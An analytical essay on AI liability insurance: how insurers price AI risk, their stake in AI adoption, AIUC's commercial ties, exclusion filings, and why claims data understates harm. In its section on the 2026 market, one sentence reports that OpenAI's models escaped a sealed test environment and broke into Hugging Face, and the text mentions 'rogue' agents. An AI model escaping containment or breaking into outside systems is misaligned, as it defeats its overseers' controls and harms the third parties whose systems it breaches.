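# Insurers as judges and promoters of AI: can their data serve as independent safety evidence?

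## How insurers price AI risk, and what would make their evidence independent

Companies that use artificial intelligence can buy insurance against some of the harm it does, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information or a hiring tool discriminating against applicants. To decide which systems to cover, on what conditions and at what price, an insurer has to judge how likely each one is to go wrong. Some writers on AI policy want the public to be able to use those judgments as evidence about safety that comes from neither the developers nor the government. But insurers may also gain as AI spreads. What can the public learn about an AI system's safety from an insurer's decision to cover it?

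### Insuring one customer-service agent

An Air Canada chatbot invented a discount that the airline then had to honor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the mistake cost 812 Canadian dollars. An airline that uses an AI agent for customer service could face far more expensive mistakes, and would want insurance against them.

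The carrier is the insurance company that bears the loss, and the premium is the price of its policy. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure the airline, on what conditions and at what price. In an invented example, the agent holds a million conversations a year. This is the exposure, the amount of activity over which the carrier counts claims. If one conversation in 20,000 ends in a claim and the average claim costs $1,600, the carrier should expect 50 claims and $80,000 in payments. It adds its running costs, a commission for whoever sold the policy and a margin for bad years, and charges $120,000. The loss ratio is claims costs divided by premiums, here about 67%.

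The calculation depends on the one-in-20,000 rate. A car insurer can estimate the equivalent rate from decades of crash records, but nobody has decades of records for AI agents, and this agent may run on a different model by next spring. If the true rate is one in 5,000, the carrier pays out $320,000 in claims but collects only $120,000 in premiums.

The airline also knows things the carrier doesn't, such as how many complaints the agent has caused and whether anyone reads the transcripts. This creates two problems. One is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. The airline might lay off the staff who check the agent's answers, for example. The other is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers, here the airlines with the worst agents, to be the most eager to buy cover. A carrier can defend itself by charging everyone more, setting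 a low limit (the most it will pay), or writing an exclusion (policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover). It can also inspect the agent, which is the only one of these defenses that produces knowledge about the agent.

The airline may never speak to the carrier, because some AI cover is sold through managing general agents, which design, sell and underwrite policies for carriers. These agents bear little or none of the loss and are usually paid by commission. Armilla AI, which sells cover for AI errors, works this way, with backing from two insurers in the Lloyd's market in London. At a 20% commission, the agent in the airline's case would earn $24,000. If the error rate turns out four times worse than everyone assumed, the carrier loses $200,000 before its own costs, and the agent keeps its $24,000 unless the contract ties commission to results.

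The carrier buys its own insurance from a reinsurer, whose main worry is many losses at once. The airline's agent probably runs on a model from one of a handful of developers. If an update causes that model to make mistakes about refunds, the mistakes will appear at every company using it in the same week, and a thousand policies will produce losses together, as one very large policy would. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, described the feared event as "1,000 or 10,000 losses" from a single provider's mistake. One error can also multiply losses within a single company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, where a human inspector might have let through one bad unit.

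The airline may also have insurance by accident, if its ordinary business policy neither names AI losses nor excludes them. Insurers call this silent cover, and they call cover that names AI losses affirmative. The difference matters to anyone using a policy as evidence, because an insurer that covers the agent silently has probably never examined it.

### Why believe an insurer, and why not

The argument for believing insurers is that they pay for their own mistakes. A carrier that wrongly accepts the airline's agent as safe has to pay the claims, whereas a consultant who made the same error would already have collected the fee. Carriers also have a reason to make their customers safer, and sometimes the means. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and CSIS points out that American states and cities still adopt the association's model codes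 as law.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects something similar for AI. If insurers won't cover systems they don't understand, companies will want testing and human oversight to get cover, and the market will do what years of advocacy by research institutes have mostly failed to do. This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has started. Riedenstein cites advice from a board adviser and a consultancy founder on how companies should prepare for insurers' withdrawal, which doesn't show that companies have changed what they do.

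The first reason to doubt insurers' evidence is that they may benefit from the growth of AI. A carrier loses money if it misjudges this airline's agent, but it may gain if ten thousand other companies deploy agents and need policies. It may also own shares in AI companies or have a commercial partnership with one. A managing general agent paid by commission depends mostly on growth. Timing makes this worse, because insurers collect premiums at once but liability claims (demands for compensation from someone alleged to be responsible for a harm) can take years to resolve. A firm can therefore sell many AI policies and gain a reputation as a judge of AI well before anyone learns whether its judgments were right.

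The threat of losses also gives an insurer more reason to be accurate in the private estimate behind its price than in a certificate, press release or published standard. A carrier could privately rate the airline's agent as mediocre, cap the policy at $1 million, exclude the worst kinds of loss, and still let the airline advertise that its agent is insured. The carrier would be neither dishonest nor at much risk, but customers would learn very little from the advertisement.

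Premiums are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the airline's premium falls from $120,000 to $90,000, the agent may have improved, a rival insurer may have cut its rates, or the new policy may cover less.

### Three tests of independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and an insurer's evidence may be independent in one respect and not in another. Three questions separate them.

1. Does the assessor gain from a favorable result?
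2. Does the assessed party control the data?
3. Can outsiders check the work?

The managing general agent in the example does badly on gain, because it earns its commission only if the airline's AI agent passes. The carrier's position is mixed, since a pass brings in premium but a mistaken pass brings in claims. A laboratory that charges the same fee for a pass and a fail does better, at least until it worries about repeat business. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* notes that Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that also publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, both evaluate the systems they insure, and it concludes that such data can't be independent "by definition". That seems too strong where the evaluator bears the loss. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, insures the performance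 of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, so a flattering evaluation would cost it money. The objection has much more force where the evaluator passes the loss to somebody else.

The weak point of most AI underwriting today is who controls the data. An airline that fills in a questionnaire, or picks the transcripts for the insurer to read, is in effect assessing itself. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and reported, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that the answers mostly drew on "views and opinions rather than data", and that underwriters collect little information on how customers use AI. Developers can also limit what insurers learn. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restricted releases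 leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

To check an insurer's work, outsiders need the questions it put to the agent, the failures it found and, later, the number of claims and the exposure behind them. A score alone is not enough. Insurance Thought Leadership observes that a hallucination rate, the share of answers in which a model makes something up, changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business setting. It contrasts this with weather insurance, where both sides can agree to pay out on the reading of a government weather station. For AI, an underwriter would need to show that a test score tracks how often losses happen and how much they cost, and that it does so across many policies. The article's author had seen no public demonstration of this.

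Evidence that passes one test can still fail the others. For instance, an insurer's claims records are largely outside the airline's control, but the public can't use them while the insurer keeps them private.

### The market in late 2026

Most insurance of AI is still silent, meaning that the policy doesn't address AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that this was true of most carriers' policies and that the market had no clear standard. In a July report with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. AIUC sells the alternative to silent cover, so it has a reason to estimate high, but brokers also describe unpriced AI risk. Lockton Re wrote in February that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite,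 or price AI risks".

Insurers are now trying to make their policies explicit about AI, mainly by excluding it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American business policies are based on. In January 2026, three of its exclusions for generative AI became available for commercial general liability policies, the basic policies that pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A second excludes only that last category, and a third applies to products and completed work. Lyons stresses that the forms are optional and that they define generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code.

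A small connection to AI may be enough to trigger the exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a building contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job and finds that a later claim falls within the exclusion. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote its own version for other kinds of policy, which applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Berkley's version could matter more to the airline than ISO's. An invented discount causes no injury or property damage, so a customer's claim over it would normally fall under errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays for professional mistakes and is one of the types of insurance Berkley's exclusion targets.

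Published figures on AI exclusions measure different stages of the process, and press reports tend to conflate them. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays April reporting by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. More recently, Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level exclusion records up to July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there were none. Rosanes (2026) cites the figure of 2,369 in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but these are filing records, and each could apply to many policies or none.

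Filing an exclusion gives an insurer permission to use it, and some insurers may want only the permission. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* listed AIG among the companies asking regulators for AI exclusions in November 2025, but AIG said it had no plans to implement them. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might hesitate, because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell when every customer uses AI, and because some carriers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are excluding AI faster than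 they are adding coverage for it. The filings are consistent with her account, but nobody has published a count of policies that would confirm it.

Insurers may next exclude agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own. On July 10, 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting such exclusions. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under some existing cyber policies, coverage for incidents like this depends on the meaning of "user". If a user is an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions at all. Rooprai and Saini (2026) reported in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that cyber insurers were changing their wording by August.

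The exclusions mostly show that insurers can't yet tell careful customers from reckless ones, so they aren't a verdict that AI is unsafe. A blanket exclusion treats a careful airline and a reckless one alike, and an insurer that could tell them apart would have little reason to exclude both.

The carriers that do look at individual systems work in a small specialty market. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million for standalone policies, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. A policy that costs a few hundred dollars probably involves little inspection. Munich Re is among the more careful insurers. Under aiSure, which it has sold since 2018, it agrees an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system falls short. Beazley's underwriters ask structured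 questions about how a customer governs its AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Insurance Thought Leadership describes total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as still "immaterial", so these insurers have few customers to learn from.

Some specialty cover also excludes the most common kind of buyer, a company that uses another company's model. The insurer AXA XL launched an AI addition to its cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It would not cover an airline that pays to use OpenAI's model. The airline would also struggle to recover its losses from OpenAI, whose standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

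AI developers themselves are underinsured. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case.

### Is AI insurable?

Scholars disagree about whether this retreat is temporary. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover a good deal of AI liability without mentioning it, and that explicit AI cover will grow from its present "tiny bits" much as cyber insurance did. They put cyber insurance in the United States at $16.6 billion a year. They also want courts and commentators to stop treating AI liability as a single category, because bodily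 injury involving AI raises different questions from other kinds of liability, and problems with one kind need not spread to the rest.

CSIS holds that AI currently fails the insurance industry's test for insurability. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for an insurable risk, among them a bounded maximum loss, a predictable average loss and a buyer who doesn't know far more than the seller. The Geneva Association, an industry-run think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it violates three, strains five and satisfies one. CSIS lists the three violated criteria twice. Both lists include maximum possible loss and unequal information, but the third criterion is average loss in one and loss frequency in the other. CSIS regards unequal information as the root of the problem, because carriers can't price moral hazard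 or adverse selection in systems they can't see into.

To show that AI has no stable average loss, CSIS groups four dissimilar cases: Air Canada's 812 dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation suit against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to a system confidently generating false content. But Arup's staff fell for criminals who used AI as a tool, the $110 million is what a plaintiff is asking for, and Anthropic's case concerned copyright. Sorted by type, as Abraham and Sharkey recommend, the cases look much more like several risks than a single risk with widely varying losses, and insurers have handled some of these risks for years under other names.

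The point about correlated losses is harder to answer, because sorting claims into categories doesn't help a carrier if one faulty model produces ten thousand claims in the same category on the same day. Abraham and Sharkey's comparison with cyber insurance is somewhat reassuring, since that market grew even though attacks on widely used software can also hit many companies at once. The comparison is less reassuring the more companies rely on the same few AI models, and no correlated loss from a shared model has yet tested the market.

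Evidence from actual losses is scarce on both sides. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a firm that sells AI insurance, but 2021 was the year before ChatGPT appeared, and a lawsuit may not lead to a payment. In October 2026, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by placing cover and was arguing against broad exclusions. Its head of risk, Nick Studer, thought that most AI losses so far were versions of familiar ones or exposed gaps in existing products, and was unsure whether anything wholly new to insurance existed.

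The choice of liability rule could also affect which AI harms are insurable, according to *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026). Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took proper care. Geistfeld argues that this could leave potential victims worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the added cost of insuring against their injuries.

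Abraham and Sharkey predict that companies will be able to buy cover. Even if they are right, the price may not reflect how safe a system is, so the public may learn little about safety from it. In CSIS's reading, cyber insurers built a large business without ever getting a clear view of their customers' security.

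## How insurers gain from AI adoption

Insurers sell more cover when more companies use AI. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe insurers as "financially motivated to enable AI adoption" because it opens a new market for them. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist are two of AIUC's founders, and Cristian Trout was consulting for the company when they wrote the article. They argue that the desire for growth also gives insurers a reason to promote safety, because an insurer profits from a new market only if it measures the risks accurately and keeps them down.

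That argument is fairly convincing for a carrier that expects to pay AI claims for the next twenty years, but less so for a firm that earns its money at the time of sale. Several of the ties between insurers and the AI industry also have little to do with claims.

### Premiums and investments

Insurers gain most obviously from premiums. AIUC's Kvist expects insurance for AI agents to be a $500 billion market by 2030 (Goldman, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025). In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC's July report, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put cyber insurance premiums at about $16 billion a year worldwide. Kvist is therefore forecasting a market some thirty times as large, and the forecast is better evidence of AIUC's ambitions than of future demand.

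Much of the evidence of demand for AI insurance comes from the industry that would sell it. In a Geneva Association (2025) survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% said they needed cover tailored to AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, according to CSIS. These are stated intentions rather than purchases. The Geneva Association's report thanks executives at AXA, Tokio Marine and Aon, among others, for interviews or editorial contributions.

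AIUC also estimates that about $200 billion of American GDP in ten years depends on insurers doing their part. Trout and colleagues explain the calculation in a footnote. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to raise American output by up to 5.4% over a decade, and AIUC assumes that this gain scales with the country's score for AI readiness, currently 0.77. Lowering the score to 0.71, for a future with weak institutions, removes about $154 billion, while raising it to 0.79 adds about $51 billion, a difference of $205 billion. AIUC attributes this whole difference to the regulation and ethics part of the score, which it treats as the best proxy for insurers' influence. That part can contribute at most 0.25 points, so attributing the 0.08-point difference to insurers assumes that they can move regulation almost a third of the way from the worst possible score to the best. The $200 billion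 estimate follows directly from this assumption, and the footnote gives no evidence for an effect that large.

Insurers also invest their premiums. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers are among the largest institutional investors in the world, so if AI lifts the economy, the industry gains "twice", through premiums and through its securities. These investments give an underwriter almost no reason to be lenient with one airline's chatbot, because no single approval will affect the stock market. They matter more when an insurer or an industry association speaks about AI policy, since a general slowdown in AI could cost insurers far more than a few bad policies.

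Not every insurer gains from AI, though. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect growth in cover for AI agents and cybersecurity but a possible decline in traditional markets such as car insurance. An insurer that mostly covers drivers could lose premium income if AI works well.

Insurers' long-run interest in growth does favor some caution. Trout and colleagues warn of an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that helped turn the American public against nuclear power, and say that avoiding one would protect both insurers' premiums and their investments. But an insurer that turns away a risky customer gives up the entire premium, while much of the benefit of a safer market goes to its competitors.

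### When the seller doesn't bear the loss

Managing general agents usually keep their commission even when the carrier loses money, though contracts can change that. Suppose an agent sells an AI policy with a $100,000 premium, keeps 20% as commission and passes the rest to the carrier. If expected losses are $60,000, the carrier expects to make $20,000 before running costs, the same amount as the agent's commission. If the customer's AI system is worse than it looked and expected losses are really $90,000, the carrier expects to lose $10,000, while the agent still earns $20,000.

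If the agent discovers the problem before signing, turning the customer away saves the carrier $10,000 and costs the agent $20,000. These incentives can affect the result even if nobody lies, because an underwriter with a sales target can decide that an ambiguous test report is good enough.

The carrier can restore some discipline by linking commission to profit. In the same example, it might pay a flat 10% plus a third of what remains after claims and the flat commission.

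| Who earns what | Expected losses of $60,000 | Expected losses of $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, flat 20% commission | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Carrier, flat 20% commission | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Agent, 10% plus a third of profit | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Carrier, 10% plus a third of profit | $20,000 | $0 |

The agent now has $10,000 of potential income that depends on how well it judges customers, but it still can't lose money on the policy, however bad the customer turns out to be. The profit share is also paid late, because liability claims are slow, and a young company may care more about this year's growth than about a payment in 2030.

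The carrier can also make the blunter threat of withdrawing its backing, but this may not deter the agent from loosening its standards. Suppose the agent sells $10 million of policies a year and earns $2 million in commission. With looser standards, it could sell $12 million and earn $2.4 million. If the carrier notices after two years and leaves, the agent has gained $800,000, about five months of its old commission. It loses money overall only if it takes longer than that to find another carrier, and it might not take that long when insurers are competing hard for business. Trout and colleagues partly blame reinsurers, who they say choose to tolerate lax underwriting among the carriers they insure.

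AIUC says its policies are backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The capital at stake is theirs, and how much AIUC itself would lose from a bad judgment depends on its contracts with them.

Even an insurer that bears the whole loss wants to reduce payouts, which isn't quite the same as reducing accidents. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that spending on lawyers is sometimes a safer investment for liability insurers than spending on safety. A good legal defense reduces what the insurer pays but doesn't help the person the AI system harmed. Trout, who was by then a research fellow at AIUC, discloses the job and says the research predated it and received no money from the company.

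### AIUC's owners, staff and aims

AIUC is the best-documented case of an AI insurer with close ties to AI developers. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. NFDG, the fund of former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, led the round. Individual investors included Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB. In *AIUC $40m*, a short commentary on an interview with Kvist, Neely (2026) says the company has now raised $40 million but doesn't make clear whether that is a new round or the total.

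Friedman invested to encourage AI adoption. According to Goldman, customers had hesitated to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, because they feared intellectual property claims, and Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years. He left for Meta's AI laboratory soon after investing. Kvist, one of the startup's three founders, was Anthropic's first product hire. Dattani, the second, is a former McKinsey partner who worked with insurers and had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The third, Brandon Wang, had earlier started a consumer underwriting business.

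Investors in AIUC gain if many companies buy AI agents and want them insured. Mann, who helped to found Anthropic, has a second interest. The agents AIUC assesses may run on Anthropic's models or a competitor's, so a finding that one model causes more failures would affect Anthropic. Small early investors rarely have a say in a company's daily work, and there is no sign that any of AIUC's investors has influenced an assessment. But Kvist has set a higher standard, arguing that AI agents need independent testing bodies, as cars do. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," Kvist told Goldman. AIUC is itself partly owned by a founder of a company whose models may run the agents it assesses.

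The effect of shared staff is harder to judge. People who have worked at Anthropic and METR know how models fail, which most underwriters don't. They may also share the developers' assumptions about which failures matter, and may want to work there again one day. Other ties encourage caution. Dattani sits on METR's board, and Kvist sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic and even extinction-level risks from AI. Someone who takes those risks seriously has a reason, unrelated to commission, to refuse a certificate. That concern might also lead AIUC to worry more about rare disasters than its insurance claims will ever justify.

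AIUC co-founder Kvist thinks that top-down rules are "hard to get right" and that developers' voluntary promises aren't enough, and offers insurance as an alternative to both. The argument could be correct, but if governments accepted it, AIUC would have more customers and developers might face fewer laws.

### Fees from the assessed company

AIUC combines a standard, tests and insurance in one business. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check a company's controls against its standard, AIUC-1. AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Kvist suggested to Goldman that systems that pass could get better insurance terms. If a company fails the tests, AIUC may therefore also lose it as an insurance customer.

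The companies being assessed want to pass for commercial reasons. Trout attributes the boom in AI insurance startups to a "trust gap" between young AI vendors and wary corporate buyers, which a certificate or proof of insurance can help to close. These vendors will prefer the assessor whose certificate is easiest to get, as long as buyers can't tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. An assessor that wants to stay in business for long has to worry that buyers will eventually learn to tell them apart.

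AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, discloses a "commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance". It says that its recommendations are vendor-neutral for that reason, and they mostly are. It asks for independent review of high-risk AI but would let a bank's own staff do the reviewing if they are competent and separate from the developers. It also warns that relying on a few assessors could spread false confidence, even though AIUC wants to lead the market itself. The response is slightly less neutral in its example of good evidence, in which an agent attempts an unauthorized refund, because it labels each safeguard with its number in AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard. AIUC also emailed the board the standard's full requirements.

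Brokers have similar interests. On July 27, 2026, Aon (2026) launched an AI Risk Diagnostic, which Reinsurance News describes as an "independent assessment" of a client's AI risks and controls. The diagnostic analyzes information that the client supplies. Aon also earns money by arranging insurance, so it could use a worrying result to sell the client more cover or advice, or a reassuring one to persuade a carrier to insure the client.

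### The July 2026 report

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors. Four work for AIUC, four for the insurer QBE, three for Aon and one for the insurer Generali. Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organization RAND have one each. The others come mainly from universities, policy institutes and finance. Only Trout, the lead author, vouches for everything in the paper. According to a note in the paper, being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer.

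A publication like this lends credibility to AIUC through its association with two leading AI developers, and to the developers, who appear alongside insurers working on the risks of their products. But the report also includes points unfavorable to the developers. It says agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, lists wrongful-death suits over chatbots, and calls for mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

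The estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026 comes from Aon, a broker that sells insurance. Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for Aon, took it from an Aon fact sheet. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* presented the figure as AIUC's finding and applied it to AI in general rather than to agents. It also mentioned the co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the broker's estimate look like a research finding associated with two AI laboratories.

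The estimate is probably right that the silent share is large, since explicit AI cover is still tiny, but it can hardly be a measurement. In the same paragraph, the report quotes a remark that insurers don't know how exposed they are to AI because they don't ask and have no data. Insurers in that position couldn't tell whether the silent share is 90% or 99%.

### Partners who supply the data

An insurer that wants to know how a customer uses AI could ask the developer that provides the model, which has the usage records. Trout and colleagues recommend such partnerships for pricing and monitoring. The insurer would get better information than any questionnaire provides, but the customer would lose some control over the data and the developer would gain some. An insurer whose prices depend on a developer's records would hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the developer, and it would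 have trouble noticing if the developer left something out.

Commercial partnerships already exist. *Verisk expands insurance AI integrations with Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Quick and Claude* (Beinsure, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Verisk was offering its insurance data through Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft Copilot and Amazon Quick. Verisk therefore benefits when insurers use those products, yet its subsidiary ISO drafts the AI exclusions that help insurers avoid AI losses. This suggests that a business tie alone is weak evidence of leniency toward AI.

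### Governments that want more AI

In China, the pressure to adopt AI comes from the state. On March 2, 2026, the science and industry ministries, the financial regulator and the intellectual property office jointly issued 20 guidelines on "sci-tech insurance". According to CSIS, the guidelines name AI as a priority for specialized insurance, along with fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. They also call for a national system of risk reserves to support this insurance and select three regions for pilots: the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already sells cover for intellectual property and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

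A Chinese carrier may therefore insure an AI system because the system belongs to a priority sector. If the reserves absorb part of the losses, the carrier will also have less to lose from a bad decision, and outsiders will learn less about the system from the carrier's willingness to insure it. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole industry. The guidelines came after that growth, so they can't have caused it, and the growth can't show whether carriers were choosing carefully what to insure.

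American regulators have given insurers no such instructions, but some American policy advisers share the Chinese goal. CSIS rejects state carriers but wants Washington to turn insurance from a "brake" on AI adoption into an "accelerator", through incident data, outside verification and a federal backstop for catastrophes. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that adoption is "stronger and faster" where companies govern AI well. Better data and verification would improve insurers' judgments whatever the motive, but a government that measures success by adoption may object when an insurer repeatedly refuses cover.

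### Gains from overstating the risk

Insurers can also profit by making AI look more dangerous than it is. In the $100,000 example, suppose expected losses are $60,000 but the carrier convinces everyone they are $90,000. To keep its $20,000 margin with $90,000 in losses, it would charge $137,500, of which the agent takes $27,500. If losses then come in at $60,000, the carrier makes $50,000. A competitor who knew the true figure could offer the same policy for much less. In car insurance one probably would, but few competitors in AI insurance have enough data to be sure of the figure.

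Insurers can profit from exclusions without raising prices. A carrier that removes AI losses from an ordinary business policy and charges the same premium collects as much money but pays out less. When AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude generative AI, it described generative AI as a "wide-ranging technology" and said related claims would probably increase. Chubb, which also filed for exclusions, tells insurance buyers that AI is making losses more severe and more uncertain. Both companies may well believe this, and it may be true, but an insurer that merely wanted to cover less would say the same.

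Frightened customers are also more likely to buy safety services, such as audits, certificates and Aon's diagnostic. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Times reported in July that some industry figures had criticized AIUC because they thought the warnings in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* were overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. Dattani replied that fear of legal liability had held back AI at larger companies. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the warnings were exaggerated.

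Two of the report's arguments lean toward alarm. It contrasts a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers' AI risk management "adequate" with another in which only one in five businesses had a "mature" way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues find this gap worrying, but "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", and many businesses use AI without using autonomous agents. The report also describes a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and costs the economy trillions. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Part of the extra cost comes from insurers suddenly withdrawing cover, which is the problem a larger AI insurance market would supposedly solve.

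The report also includes AIUC's own rough index, which shows that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, even as the worst losses grew. Both trends could be real, but they also suit a seller of insurance, because larger losses frighten customers into buying cover while a falling incident rate makes the risk look manageable to the carriers that provide it.

An insurer can exaggerate the danger of AI agents in general and still be too lenient with the particular agent it is assessing, because alarm helps to attract customers and leniency helps to keep them. These biases don't cancel out, since an insurer's public warnings may overstate risk while its certificates may understate it.

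*AI Risk*, from the German insurer Allianz (July 2026), shows how hard it is to catch an exaggerated warning. It acknowledges that losses from AI are still comparatively low, but says that losses have historically lagged behind adoption and can then grow quickly. This is a reasonable view of a new technology, but it means that a year with few losses doesn't count against the warning, and it could take several years of claims to find out whether Allianz was right.

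## What claims and losses can show about safety

Insurance claims are harder to exaggerate than insurers' warnings about AI, because insurers have to pay the claims. Over time, claims should show whether the warnings were justified. But an AI system can harm many people without leading to any claims, and claims can fall while the system remains just as dangerous.

### From a harm to a recorded loss

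The airline's customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year, and its carrier expects to pay 50 claims. Before the carrier pays any of them, a customer has to notice that the agent gave a wrong answer and that the answer cost money. Someone has to trace the error to the agent rather than, say, to a confusing page about fares. The customer has to claim, the policy has to cover that kind of loss, and the claim has to end in a payment. On average, then:

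recorded losses = exposure × harm rate × P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(claimed) × P(covered) × P(paid)

Each P is the probability that a harm passes that step, given that it passed the earlier ones. Suppose the agent harms one customer in 500, or 2,000 a year. Half of them notice the harm, and half of those trace it to the agent. A quarter of those 500 customers file a claim, the policy covers 80% of the claims, and half of the covered claims end in a payment. The carrier makes 50 payments, so it records a loss for only one harm in 40.

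The table changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Customers harmed | Losses in the carrier's records | Losses the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 50 | 50 |
| A new exclusion cuts the covered share from 80% to 8% | 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| A stronger legal defense halves the share of covered claims that end in payment | 2,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Four in five payments come with a confidentiality agreement | 2,000 | 50 | 10 |
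| The agent makes half as many mistakes | 1,000 | 25 | 25 |

Better lawyers and a better AI agent each bring recorded losses down to 25, so an outsider who saw only the total couldn't tell which had caused the drop. A confidential settlement hides a loss from the public but not from the insurer. If the airline quietly refunds a customer because the amount is below its deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears), the insurer may not learn of the loss either.

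Nobody knows the real probabilities for AI, but some evidence suggests that they are low and differ by type of harm. Even reported harms often can't be traced. According to TIME, more than a third of recorded AI incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. A dispute over who caused a loss can involve the developer, the data provider, the firm that integrated the system and the user. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* notes that the resulting losses fall under several types of policy. An insurer that files the airline's claim under professional mistakes may never label it as an AI loss.

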